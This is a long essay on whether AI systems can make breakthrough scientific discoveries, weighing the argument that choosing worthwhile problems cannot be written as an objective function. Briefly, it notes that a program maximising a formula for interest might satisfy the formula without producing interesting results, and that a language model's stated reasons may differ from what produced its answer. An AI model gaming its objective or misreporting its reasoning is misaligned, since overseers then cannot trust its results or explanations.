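# Can AI systems make breakthrough scientific discoveries? The argument that interest and specialisation cannot be captured by an objective function

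## The claim, the argument against it and the terms both use

Automated scientific discovery is the production of new scientific knowledge by computer systems, with people doing progressively less of the work. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have pursued it since the 1950s. Several of them, and more recently the heads of companies that build large AI systems, have forecast that machines will make major discoveries of their own. An objection almost as old as these forecasts is that scientists must choose something worth working on before they can find anything important, that this choice comes from personal interest and years of specialisation, and that nobody can turn interest into a score for a machine to maximise. If so, AI will remain a tool for people who already know what they want to find out.

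Forecasters and sceptics often mean different things by "discovery", so it helps to see what each forecast actually promised.

### What the forecasters promised

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell were among the founders of AI research. On 14 November 1957 Simon addressed the Operations Research Society of America. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contains four predictions for the next ten years. Three were that a computer would be world chess champion, would write music that critics valued, and would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". The fourth concerned theories in psychology.

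The chess prediction came true after forty years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 (Conversable Economist, 2020). About half a century after the address, the computer scientist Simon Colton reviewed the candidates for the predicted theorem in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*. He found none that a computer had both discovered and proved and that mathematicians accepted as important. Programs had by then produced important conjectures and proofs of known results, so the unmet requirement was importance. Colton remarks that defining a new concept in number theory is fairly easy, but mathematicians are unlikely to call it a discovery if it has no interesting provable properties and no bearing on earlier results.

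Simon and Newell anticipated part of this objection in their address, in nearly the terms used today. They divided problems into well-structured ones, which a person can state in numbers and solve by known techniques, and ill-structured ones. Among the sources of ill structure they listed cases where "the objective function, the goal, is vague and nonquantitative", such as judging the quality of an educational system. They expected programs to overcome this difficulty soon.

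The biologist Hiroaki Kitano set a longer-term target. Kitano (2016), in *Artificial intelligence to win the Nobel Prize and beyond*, called for a system whose biomedical discoveries would deserve the prize. Kitano (2021), in *Nobel Turing Challenge*, set a date of 2050 and two goals. The system should do research at scale and with a high degree of autonomy, and it should be "capable of making strategic choices on the topic of research" and of explaining why its findings have value. The target therefore includes choosing what to research, yet Kitano's preferred method would avoid much of that choice. He proposes generating and testing as many hypotheses as possible, without ranking them by expected importance, and relying on some of them turning out to be major.

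Company heads have forecast shorter waits. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 (quoted in the blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024). "Discovery" here means the progress of whole fields, and the 5 to 10 years begin only once "powerful AI" exists. In January 2026 Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further, and neither forecast is due yet.

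In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would likely bring "systems that can figure out novel insights". OpenAI's mathematical results of 2026 fit that description on most readings, but far smaller results would too, since an insight can be new and still matter to very few people.

OpenAI's own research targets are more exact. In autumn 2025, The Information reported that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, aimed for AI systems working at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and more advanced automated research by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The measurements are OpenAI's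 own, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range over the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention.

The same document sorts the output of OpenAI's agents by phase of research, and only a minimal fraction is high-level planning. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone can state what they have decided to study in a few words. The document's statement that people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue is stronger evidence. The automated researcher due in March 2028 is also meant to work under human supervision, on deep learning (the method behind today's AI systems) and on keeping such systems safe. OpenAI could meet that target with people choosing every question, so a sceptic could accept the result without conceding anything.

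### The argument, premise by premise

The sceptical case relies on the idea of an objective function, a rule that gives every possible output or action a number. A system is trained or run to make that number as high (or as low) as possible. For example, a route planner's objective function is the total length of the route in kilometres, and the planner looks for the shortest route. The sceptical argument has three premises.

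1. Breakthrough discovery requires the discoverer to choose what is worth pursuing.
2. That choice, which rests on interest and specialisation, cannot be written as an objective function or learned by optimising one.
3. AI systems can do only what optimising an objective function gives them.

Therefore AI systems cannot make breakthrough discoveries, and they remain tools for the people who do.

A breakthrough here means a discovery that changes what researchers in a field can do or which questions they ask next, rather than another result of a familiar kind. Interest means wanting to pursue a question for its own sake, and specialisation means committing time to one line of work at the expense of others. If all three premises are true, AI will make no breakthroughs. The last clause, about tools, needs a further step, because a system might do routine science entirely on its own without ever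 making a breakthrough.

No single author seems to have made the argument in exactly this form. It is reconstructed from several writers, most of whom hold only part of it.

The nearest match is *Implications of Automating Science* (2023), in which the philosopher Kureha reports the argument without endorsing it. He starts from Ada Lovelace's remark that Charles Babbage's calculating engine could do only what its programmers told it to do. Alan Turing answered in 1950 that a person's original work may likewise grow out of what they were taught. Sceptics then refined the objection, arguing that creativity requires autonomy, the freedom to set one's own goals, and that a machine that does only what its program dictates has none. Kureha finds this reasonable for the systems of the day, but sees no good reason to think machines could never have such autonomy. He also recounts Henri Poincaré's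 1908 argument that combining ideas is easy, but most combinations are worthless and the rules for picking out the good ones are too subtle for a machine to apply. This is very close to the second premise, and Kureha fairly objects that Poincaré's argument seems to assume what it should prove.

Other versions of the argument are blunter. Davies, in *Why AI cannot innovate*, asserts that nobody can program a computer to tell the valuable from the useless. A commenter replied that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, picks good moves out of countless useless ones. That answer works for Go, because the rules define winning. emlyon's *Could generative AI make a genuine scientific breakthrough* says the obstacle is that imagination and cultural intuition are hard to translate into a "computable representation". RAND's commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can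 Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) complicates the case for both sides. It argues that producing a correct new result is not terribly hard, while producing an interesting one is. But what a research community finds interesting depends partly on fashion and on subjective ideas of beauty. If that is right, an objective function for interest would have to track a changing standard, and the human judgement it failed to capture would also be less reliable than sceptics suppose.

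Advocates of automated science concede part of the third premise, at least as a description of results so far. In *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, Zenil, Tegnér, Kitano and colleagues (2023) observe that the successes up to then came on problems with a well-defined measure of performance, such as chess, Go and protein folding. Under the third premise this limit is permanent, but they treat it as one for new methods to overcome.

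### Two recent sceptics, and how much of the argument they hold

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, defended the first premise in a widely read 2025 essay, *The Einstein AI model*. He begins with his own career. He was a straight-A student who could guess what an examiner would ask, but as a doctoral student he was a mediocre researcher who could not invent anything that wasn't already more or less in the books. He concludes that Einstein was not a scaled-up good student, and that the decisive skill is asking a question that everyone else has missed or thought foolish, as Copernicus did against all the accepted knowledge of his day. His other main example is CRISPR, which biologists had long regarded as a bacterial immune system before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes.

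Wolf argues that current AI models are trained and tested like students. The hard benchmarks consist of closed questions with known answers, and he says the result is a country of "yes-men on servers". He made the same point to Fortune (2025), saying that in big discoveries people want the most interesting result, which is seldom the most likely one.

Wolf said before the mathematical results of 2026 what he would not count as a paradigm shift, so it would be unfair to accuse him of changing his standard in response to them. He considered AlphaGo's "move 37", which many people took as a sign of machine creativity, a straight-A answer to a question defined by the rules of Go; matching Einstein would mean inventing Go. He also expected that models would soon produce a formal proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' efforts, and did not count that as a paradigm shift either.

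His evidence is thin. He cites famous cases but doesn't count how many breakthroughs began with a heretical question and how many with a question that everyone in the field was already asking. He says that paradigm shifts usually earn Nobel prizes, but the prize also goes to work on questions the field was already asking. The developers of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, shared the 2024 chemistry prize for progress on one such problem. It was so well posed that the field ran a competition every two years to score attempts at it, as Zenil and colleagues describe.

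More surprisingly, Wolf does not seem to believe the second premise. He is pessimistic about what will happen "if we just continue on current trends", and he wants researchers to find a way to incentivise models to question what they know. He suggests testing a model on a recent discovery it has not yet seen, to check whether it starts asking the right questions. He would hardly propose this test if he thought such questioning was impossible for a model. The test would also produce a score that developers could train a system to raise, though it is open whether the training would produce real questioning or a good imitation.

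The philosopher Alessandra Buccella (2026) argues on different grounds in *Should We Expect AI to 'Do' Science?*, which never mentions objective functions. Her first argument is that AI models depend on what people have already found out. AlphaFold, for example, would have failed without the known protein structures its developers trained it on. This is true but proves little alone, because human scientists also start from inherited knowledge (Turing's reply to Lovelace applies here too). Her second, deeper argument is that science is a social enterprise in which people with various interests and a shared commitment to honesty debate, interpret and agree on standards, and that its authority comes from this human activity. She therefore thinks a fully automated substitute would be a caricature of science.

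No experiment could refute this second argument, because it is about what should count as science. On Buccella's account, a machine might cure a disease in a way no person had thought of and still not have done science. Her argument therefore has little bearing on the forecasts, most of which are about results.

### How the machines learn, and what they end up pursuing

The second and third premises are claims about machine learning, and a reader needs a few of its terms to judge them.

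To train a model on labelled examples, developers give it many inputs with the right answer attached, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog". The objective function measures how much the model's answers differ from the labels, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce that difference. Kitano recounts that developers trained part of AlphaGo this way on records of human games, where the label for each position was the move a person had played.

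In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more frequent. The system does not need to be shown the right answers. In Go, the reward can be as simple as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, began with random moves and learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. It became stronger than AlphaGo.

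A large language model is a network trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word, or more precisely the next fragment of a word. If the model gives probability *p* to the word that actually comes next, the usual penalty is −ln *p*. When the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", the penalty is about 0.1 for a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 for one that gave it 0.1. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average penalty over the whole text. The finished model computes its predictions from those weights and can continue sentences that nobody has written before, so Davies is wrong to describe it as looking through the internet for similar sentences and tallying which words came next. Developers then train the model further, on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, so its output is no longer a plain estimate of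 what people usually write.

An AI agent is a system, today usually built around a language model, that repeatedly uses a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step. To find out why a program crashes, an agent might read the error log, change a line and run the program again. The "AI scientists" that several companies offer are elaborate agents. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports that one of them, Carl, from the company Autoscience, wrote four papers with varying amounts of human input, three of which passed double-blind review for an AI conference.

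The objective function used to train each of these systems is distinct from what the finished model pursues in use. When a mathematician asks a language model for a proof, nothing computes −ln *p*, because there is no existing text to compare the answer with. The model works towards a proof, although the formula used to train it doesn't mention proofs. A human parallel is Wolf's school, which rewarded marks and left him with a talent for guessing examiners' intentions. Another pupil under the same marking scheme might have developed a lasting love of chemistry.

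The third premise has two readings. It may mean that everything a trained system can do came from optimisation somewhere in its history. That is nearly a truism for such systems, but the second premise must then be the very strong claim that no optimisation of anything, however indirect, could ever give a system good judgement about what to work on. Or the third premise may mean that a system can pursue nothing beyond its training objective. The second premise then need only be that nobody knows how to write the choice of a problem as a formula, but the third looks false, as the example of a mathematician asking a system for a proof suggests. A defender can fairly reply that the mathematician supplied that goal, since pursuing a goal someone else supplies is different from choosing one.

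### Which evidence bears on which premise

The history of science can test the first premise, though its cases are hard to interpret. Kitano offers two Nobel-winning discoveries as examples of search and optimisation. Shinya Yamanaka set out to turn ordinary cells back into stem cells and searched until he found four genetic factors that did it. The work on plastics that conduct electricity began when an intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory used far too much of a chemical. Both discoveries relied heavily on search. But Yamanaka had picked the goal, and Shirakawa had noticed that a botched experiment was worth following up, so both also depended on human judgement about what to pursue, at different points. A breakthrough from the unranked, exhaustive search that Kitano favours would count much more strongly against the first premise. So would a machine's answer to somebody else's question,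 if it changed the field, because the premise says that the discoverer must choose what to pursue.

Short of that, success on problems that people have posed does not refute the second premise. The cognitive scientists Battleday and Gershman class solving such problems as easy, and the "hard problem", as Dawsonite's *Can AI make scientific discoveries?* (2024) summarises it, is to find and define new questions. The work that bears on the second premise tries to quantify interest, or to train models on researchers' judgements of which ideas deserve effort. Because the premise is that something cannot be done, one clear success would refute it, while failures are much weaker evidence in its favour. In the experiment reported in *Generative AI lacks the human creativity to achieve scientific discovery from scratch* (2025), for instance, a generative AI system played a scientist investigating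 a Nobel-worthy question in molecular genetics and made only incremental discoveries. That result is evidence about a system of its time, but almost none about what optimisation can or cannot produce.

Testing the third premise requires observing whether finished systems, when nobody has told them what to study, settle on a question, stay with it, and choose better than chance. OpenAI's statement that its people still set the priorities does not show whether the systems can do this. People may still make the choice because the agents choose badly, or because the company does not want to hand it over.

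## What counts as a discovery, and when a machine is more than a tool

When OpenAI released its models o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, its president, Greg Brockman, said that top scientists credited them with "legitimately good and useful novel ideas". RAND used the remark to introduce a prediction that experts will struggle to agree on what counts as a discovery by an AI. One reason is that a good idea is not yet a discovery, because someone still has to find out whether it is true and usually also why it matters.

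### Discovery, invention and breakthrough

A discovery adds true knowledge that nobody in the field had before, such as a fact, an object, a law or a proof. An invention is a new thing or method devised to do a job. The same work often produces both. Doudna and Charpentier, for example, discovered how a bacterial defence cuts DNA and invented a way of aiming the cut. Most discoveries are not breakthroughs, because they leave a field's methods and questions much as they were.

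Accidental finds are hard to classify under any definition of discovery. In 1974 farmers digging a well in Lintong County, China, struck pieces of clay figures, and archaeologists established that these belonged to the Terracotta Army, which guards the tomb of China's first emperor. Duede and Friedman (2025), in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, think it natural to say that the farmers did not make a scientific discovery. They contrast the farmers with Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967, as a second-year doctoral student watching the charts of a new radio telescope, she noticed a regularly recurring mark that she called "scruff". She could not explain it, but she kept recording that patch of sky and took the charts to her supervisor, Antony Hewish. The source turned out to be the first known pulsar, a star that sends out regular radio pulses.

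Hardly anyone denies that Bell Burnell discovered pulsars, although she didn't know at first what they were. So a discoverer doesn't have to understand a finding, but does have to notice that it needs explaining. A finding that nobody understands or follows up has not yet added to the field's knowledge.

Mathematicians usually believe a famous conjecture long before anyone proves it. Pierre de Fermat wrote down his last theorem around 1637, and Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. The theorem has few uses. Wiles's proof was a breakthrough because he reached it by proving a large part of a second conjecture, which connects two distant areas of number theory, and mathematicians have built on his methods ever since. A proof that settled the question but offered no new methods could be just as famous without being a breakthrough.

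New concepts are harder to classify. In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists described electricity and magnetism with many separate laws. James Clerk Maxwell replaced these with a few equations for the electromagnetic field, which implied that waves could travel through space, including low-frequency waves that nobody had detected. The field concept was closer to an invention, since physicists devised it to describe what they saw. The radio waves that Heinrich Hertz produced in the 1880s were a discovery, but nobody could have looked for them without the concept. Cases like this are probably the best support for the view that discovery depends on asking a new question.

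Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, which tells the Maxwell story, claims that a system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted every result and would never have found radio. That is speculation, but a case from medicine makes it easier to believe. William Farr, a nineteenth-century physician, mapped cholera deaths in London and found that they clustered at low elevations, where he thought foul air collected. In fact the low districts were closer to the contaminated Thames, but he couldn't see this from his records because he had organised them around air quality. A program trained on the same records could have found subtler patterns and still missed the water. A system that could request different records would be in a better position, though it would first need some reason to suspect the water.

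### Normal science, revolutions and kinds of creativity

Wolf complained that current AI would not produce paradigm shifts, a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In Kuhn's 1962 account, researchers spend most of their time on normal science, using a shared paradigm (a body of theory, methods and model solutions) to solve puzzles that they expect to have an answer. Results that don't fit pile up, and occasionally researchers replace the whole paradigm with another, which Kuhn called revolutionary science.

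Scientific revolutions can be hard to recognise at the time. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the ether, the medium in which physicists thought light waves travelled, and found none. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it become shorter, while Einstein dropped the ether altogether. According to Asimov Press, the two theories at first explained the known data about equally well, and Einstein's proved better because it led to much more, including the equivalence of mass and energy. Someone who scored the theories in 1905 by their fit to the data would have had little reason to prefer Einstein's.

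A breakthrough can also happen within normal science. AlphaFold changed what biologists can do without overturning their theory of proteins. The claim that AI will make no breakthroughs is therefore much stronger than the claim that it will start no revolutions, and evidence against the first may not refute the second. The Asimov Press essay raises a worry of the second kind, that science will become "hypernormal", with ever better predictions inside existing frameworks and less ability to ask new kinds of question.

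Kuhn's distinction is about what happens to a field, while Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, looked at what happens to the ideas. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, quote her three types of creativity: combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploring a conceptual space (a style of thought with its own structure), and transforming such a space. For example, a chess player explores the space by finding a new opening, and would transform it by changing how the pieces move.

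People can easily mistake exploration for transformation. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built the Automated Mathematician, a program that combined and varied simple mathematical ideas and kept the results that seemed interesting. It reportedly rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. But many of its "new" concepts were already implicit in the way Lenat wrote mathematics into the program.

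Even if AI only recombines what it has read, as people often say, it doesn't follow that AI cannot start a revolution. Darwin took ideas from Charles Lyell's geology and the idea of competition for resources from Thomas Malthus's economics. In Boden's terms this was at least partly combination, and it led to a revolution in Kuhn's sense.

### The four steps of discovery

When judging a particular case, it helps to ask who did each part of the work. A discovery involves four steps: choosing the question, setting the standard of success, finding the answer, and recognising why the answer matters. The steps can happen in a different order, as when Bell Burnell recorded a pulsar's signal on her chart before she had a question for it to answer.

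In Duede and Friedman's main AI example, people and a machine divide the steps between them. The example is online bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few fixed-capacity bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time and later items are unknown. A standard rule called best fit puts each item in the bin where it will leave the least space. Researchers chose the question, which was how to find a better rule. They also set the standard of success, using a program that simulated the packing and gave each valid rule a score of minus the number of bins it used. That score is an objective function. A language model then wrote candidate rules as computer code, and the system repeatedly fed the best ones back to the model and prompted it to improve them, about a million times.

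The resulting rule starts from best fit. It changes the score of the best-fitting bin by multiplying it by the size of the item and subtracting the fourth power of the space that would be left. A gap of 2 units lowers the score by 16 points and a gap of 10 lowers it by 10,000, so the item tends to go into a roomier bin unless the fit is close. This avoids small gaps that nothing will fill. Nobody had considered the rule before the machine found it, and people then judged what it was worth.

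A discoverer can answer a question that somebody else chose, which counts against the sceptics' first premise, that a discoverer must choose what is worth pursuing. Around 1930 Bell Telephone Laboratories asked a young engineer, Karl Jansky, to find out what caused the static on radio-telephone links across the Atlantic. He traced most of it to thunderstorms and a faint remaining hiss to the Milky Way. His employer had asked the question for commercial reasons, and his answer was the breakthrough that began radio astronomy.

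Whether a result changes a field depends on the result and on who takes it up. A defender of the premise could fairly point out that Jansky chose to keep chasing a hiss too weak to matter much to telephone calls, and Bell Burnell made the same sort of choice when she persisted with the scruff on her chart. But if Hewish had ordered her to track down every odd mark, astronomers would still have discovered pulsars.

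So the premise is false as stated, and only the weaker claim remains that somebody has to choose a question worth answering. This may keep people indispensable for as long as machines choose questions badly, but it does not rule out a machine making a breakthrough on a question that a person has posed.

### Who gets the credit when a machine finds the answer

In a 2025 paper that Duede and Friedman quote, the philosopher Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini argues that a finding counts as a discovery only if it is linked to the finder's competence in the field. The finder must also have some insight into that competence. She reasons that a discovery is an achievement, and a child who falls through a hole into Nero's buried palace has not achieved anything. On this view, AI systems fall short because their workings are so opaque. Nobody can tell whether an output came from the relevant features of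 a phenomenon or from accidental ones, and the reasons a language model gives for an answer may not be the ones that produced it.

Duede and Friedman reply that Bell Burnell could not have explained the significance of the scruff either, so competence cannot be essential. But in their own account she could tell the scruff apart from everything else on the chart, which is surely a competence of some kind.

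The example refutes only a demanding version of the principle, which requires the finder to be able to explain why the finding matters. Duede and Friedman make a stronger point when they say that whether a given system is competent is an empirical question. Even if current machines lack the necessary abilities, that does not show that machines always will.

Duede and Friedman propose judging discoverers by their results, not their abilities. They suggest that a discoverer either reveals a gap in what is known or bridges one. Bell Burnell revealed a gap. Palaeontologists bridged one in 2004 when, after years of searching the Canadian Arctic, they found Tiktaalik, a fossil intermediate between fish and four-legged animals. Everyone in their field already knew about that gap. The bin-packing system also bridged a gap, so Duede and Friedman count it as a discoverer, though not as a scientist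 or a candidate for prizes. They also imagine a future AlphaFold predicting a protein's structure, which an automated process then uses to make a drug for hair loss. They say it would be odd to claim that the structure had been used but never discovered. That seems right, but it shows only that a discovery took place, not who made it.

The account also has trouble with the Lintong farmers, whose digging did expose a gap in what historians knew. Duede and Friedman exclude them because an accident is not a success. But it is hard to distinguish a success from an accident without mentioning the finder's abilities, which the account treats as irrelevant.

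Duede and Friedman's line between discoverers and calculators is also shaky. They say a calculator only speeds up work that people could in principle do. Mario Krenn's program Melvin designed a quantum experiment that had eluded his group, and the experiment worked when they built it. His colleague Robert Fickler told Quanta Magazine (*What Happens When AI Starts to Ask the Questions*, 2025) that he felt "we could have come up with it as well", but added, "But we didn't." By Duede and Friedman's test, whether Melvin counts as a calculator would depend on whether Fickler was right that the group could have designed the experiment.

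Duede and Friedman mention an alternative view from Elinor Clark and Donal Khosrowi, who assign a discovery to a collective, which may include machines, and share the credit within it. A contribution earns more credit if the result depended on it, if nobody else could easily have supplied it, and if it was laborious, direct, original or independent. They argue that looking for a single discoverer is a mistake even when everyone involved is human. Several scientists had seen penicillin hold back bacteria before Alexander Fleming did, and others later turned it into a drug. AlphaFold does well on most of these criteria but poorly on independence, because people chose its question and training method.

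This is a sensible way to share credit, but it does little to resolve the disagreement between sceptics and their critics. The sceptics care about independence, and the criteria have no fixed weights, so two people could agree on everything AlphaFold did and still disagree about how large its share of the credit was. *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (2026) puts the question more usefully by asking which of a researcher's functions machine-learning systems already perform.

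Krenn and Champion are more interested in building an artificial scientist than in crediting one. They think a tool becomes an autonomous scientist only when it has counterparts of understanding, curiosity, surprise and interest. They therefore want philosophers to define these traits in terms that apply to both people and machines, and engineers to turn the definitions into objectives that a machine can compute. If the programme succeeds, the premise that no objective function can capture interest is false.

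Their evidence that philosophy can help comes from Krenn's own work. His programs kept producing experimental designs that took weeks to understand. The philosopher Henk de Regt argues that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. Krenn came across this account around 2019, and it led him and his colleagues to write Theseus, an algorithm that presents its solutions as simplified graphs, which people can usually understand at once.

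Theseus succeeds in helping people understand, but that doesn't show that the machine understands anything. Krenn and Champion admit that they have no computable version of de Regt's criterion and cannot yet explain what makes an idea interesting. They also raise Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people make it a target. A program that maximises a formula for interest might learn to satisfy the formula without producing results that interest scientists.

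A later project of Krenn's shows that finding a design and understanding it can be separate steps in a discovery. His team's AI system produced more than a dozen designs for gravitational-wave detectors that are, at least in theory, more sensitive than existing ones. The team could confirm the calculations, but after half a year of analysis they still could not explain why the designs worked.

### Does a scientist have to set the problem?

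Lee Cronin, a chemist at the University of Glasgow, has stated the tool view more bluntly than any of these philosophers. He said on Twitter that AI "cannot in principle" do science because it "is not autonomous" and "does not come up with its own problems to solve". 4gravitons, who discusses the remark in *AI Can’t Do Science…And Neither Can Other Humans*, did not know its context. Cronin similarly told ChemistryViews that AI and machine learning are "just mathematical techniques", useful alongside the scientific method. Jaeger (2023) is equally firm that algorithms are automated tools for computation and will remain so.

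The words "in principle" make this a very strong claim. The view that today's systems are bad at finding problems is much easier to defend, and the 4gravitons blogger grants it. Buccella (2026), in *AI cannot automate science*, also warns that AI systems can recommend unrealistic or irrelevant experiments because they lack common sense.

The blogger first answers the strong claim with a technical point, that anyone can turn a language model into an agent that acts without a user's instruction at each step. Cronin could object that a person built the agent for a purpose, but by that standard people may not be autonomous either. The blogger imagines a physicist who raises a child around physics and talks about the field's hard problems at dinner, and the child becomes a successful physicist. Outsiders also influence what whole fields work on, since voters elect representatives who fund agencies,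 and the agencies pay scientists whose problems they like. Someone who insists that any outside influence on goals destroys autonomy would have to conclude that no other scientist is autonomous.

Cronin's own career offers some support to both sides. His company, Chemify, designs and makes molecules for customers who bring it a problem, such as a protein they want a drug to act on. Taken literally, his remark would make tools of Chemify's chemists. But as he explained in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 312*, he started building chemistry robots because he wanted to know how chemistry becomes biology, and the software and machines he needed did not exist. No customer had asked him that question. He presumably has this difference in mind, and the example of the physicist's child doesn't remove it. A funding agency may decide that cancer matters, but the scientist picks the protein, can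 drop it when the results disappoint, and sometimes comes back with a question the agency had not thought of.

Whether Cronin's claim holds depends on what autonomy means. If it means working unattended, engineers may well achieve it. Hector Zenil, quoted in King's College London's *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* (2026), expects systems that do science "without a scientist in the loop". If autonomy means having goals with no outside source, people lack it too. Timaite and Castelle reject the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual, and scientific practice partly supports them, because what a researcher can choose depends heavily on colleagues, instruments and money.

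A defender of the argument could instead appeal to biology. Living things have to keep themselves alive, so some things matter to them whatever anyone tells them to do, while a programmer sets a program's target. This difference would at least justify the words "in principle" for machines of the present kind. But needing food is very different from wondering about a hiss from the Milky Way, and much of what leads people from one to the other is teaching, reward and example, which are also outside influences.

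Cronin's claim is most convincing if autonomy means the ability to notice when a problem someone else has set is badly posed or not worth the time, and to replace it with a better one. Good scientists do this, and researchers could test whether a machine does. They could give an agent a poor question, with enough time and data to discover the flaw, and see whether it carries on. If it proposes another question, specialists could compare that question with ones people had proposed, without knowing which came from the agent. The claim would then be about what particular systems can do, and Cronin would have to drop the words "in principle".

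## Can the choice of a problem be written as an objective function?

An agent that abandons a poor question for a better one needs a way to tell which is better. The sceptics' second premise is that no objective function can do this, whether a person writes it or a machine learns it. This premise could mean any of three things.

1. Nobody can write the function down. To refute this, somebody would have to write one, run a system that maximises it, and find that specialists think the questions it picks are worth pursuing.
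2. No such function exists, written or unwritten. A mathematical proof that one exists would refute this, even if nobody could work out its values.
3. The function exists, but no machine can learn it from the data there are. A trained model that chose well among questions it had never seen would refute this.

Even a good argument that nobody can write down a formula for interest does not show that a machine couldn't learn one. Nobody has written a formula that tells a cat from a dog by the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, yet networks trained on labelled photographs do it well.

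### Posing a problem and solving it

Battleday and Gershman (2024) make the most careful case, in *Artificial intelligence for science*, that nobody can yet write down an objective function for choosing problems. In what they call the easy problem, a scientist specifies a function to optimise by defining its input, its output and how to compare the output with the right answer. For protein structure, the input is a sequence of amino acids, the output is a three-dimensional shape, and the comparison measures the average distance between the amino acids' predicted and correct positions. Optimising the function may still take years of engineering.

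The hard problem is coming up with such a specification. Battleday and Gershman divide it into two parts. Domain specification means deciding which phenomena a theory has to explain, and constraint specification means deciding what existing knowledge the theory must be consistent with. Once a scientist has settled both, only the search for a theory remains, which is an easy problem in their sense.

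Scientists usually go through this process more than once. They redraw the domain or the constraints and search again when they find that their theory contradicts itself or could explain more than they intended, or when somebody reports a new phenomenon. In most AI systems for science, the developers set both the domain and the constraints at the start, and the system cannot change them. The hard problem also arises outside scientific revolutions, since any first-year graduate student looking for a topic faces a modest version of it.

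Their best example is the discovery of oxygen. Eighteenth-century chemists knew that slowly heated lead gains weight and turns into a substance they called a calx. This was hard to explain, because they also believed that heating a metal drives out an inflammable substance, phlogiston. In 1774 Joseph Priestley collected an unusual gas from the calx of mercury. Antoine Lavoisier later named it oxygen and argued that it enters a metal during heating, which explains the extra weight.

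In 1986 Donald Rose and Pat Langley published STAHLp, a program meant to reproduce this discovery. It started from two beliefs:

- mercury = mercury calx + phlogiston
- mercury calx = mercury + oxygen

The first was the old theory and the second was Priestley's observation. If the program replaces "mercury" in the second belief with what the first says it is made of, it gets

mercury calx = mercury calx + phlogiston + oxygen.

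Cancelling the calx leaves phlogiston and oxygen equal to nothing. STAHLp detects such contradictions, traces each side back to the beliefs it came from, and makes the correction that affects the fewest other beliefs. Here it adds oxygen to the left side of the first belief, so that mercury and oxygen together yield calx and phlogiston. Oxygen now combines with the metal, as Lavoisier said, but a further correction would have to remove the phlogiston.

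Lavoisier had no such list. Most chemists in continental Europe did not think air had chemical properties or could combine with anything, so "oxygen" was not a permissible entry in a chemical equation. They weighed solids and liquids before and after a reaction but did not routinely measure the surrounding air. The total weights before and after seldom matched, but this did not trouble them much because they thought some substances could dissipate.

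Lavoisier first had to decide that air belonged in chemistry. He then measured the volume of air a reaction took up or gave off and used the air's density to convert it into weight. When the results still disagreed, he concluded that there were several kinds of air with different densities, which led to new equipment for measuring them. Only then could he require that the total weight before a reaction equal the total weight after it. Battleday and Gershman point out that this requirement was an objective function that Lavoisier had to construct.

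Rose and Langley had also picked two convenient facts out of a confusing record. A good deal of evidence on whether metals other than lead gained weight was inconclusive or even negative.

Battleday and Gershman are right about STAHLp, but the example gives the sceptics less support than it seems to. Lavoisier's objective, to make the weights balance, is easy to write down. The hard part in the 1770s was seeing that this was the objective to adopt. The difficulty therefore lies in choosing among objective functions, and it does not follow that the right one is too subtle for a formula.

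AI Feynman, a program by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark, has the same limitation in physics. It searches for a formula that fits a table of measurements. It recovers Newton's law of gravity from a table that lists the force between two bodies, their masses, their six coordinates and the gravitational constant. But whoever drew up the table had already chosen the quantities that mattered, which Newton had to work out for himself.

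This disagreement continues an older one between the philosopher Karl Popper and Herbert Simon. Popper held that logic applies to testing a theory but not to thinking one up. Simon replied in 1973 that discovery does have a logic, because a scientist can search through hypotheses systematically. Battleday and Gershman object that Simon described only a logic of problem solving, since his search begins with a stated problem and a ready-made set of concepts.

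That criticism is fair, but it abandons much of Popper's position. If a program can find a new theory once somebody has posed the problem, then thinking up theories is partly mechanical, and what remains unexplained is how people pose problems. That may be explained too. Battleday and Gershman want psychologists to study how scientists formulate problems, in enough detail for engineers to build systems that do the same. They said in 2024 that only humans could solve the hard problem "for now", so they don't support the claim that no machine ever will.

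### Prediction as the objective of science

If science as a whole has one goal, we may not need a separate function for choosing problems. OECD's *A framework for evaluating the AI-driven automation of science* proposes such a goal. It starts from the view that science exists to build models that predict what will happen, so a natural objective function for an AI system is how well it predicts the results of experiments. Those results are also a good test of the system, because nature is not deliberately misleading.

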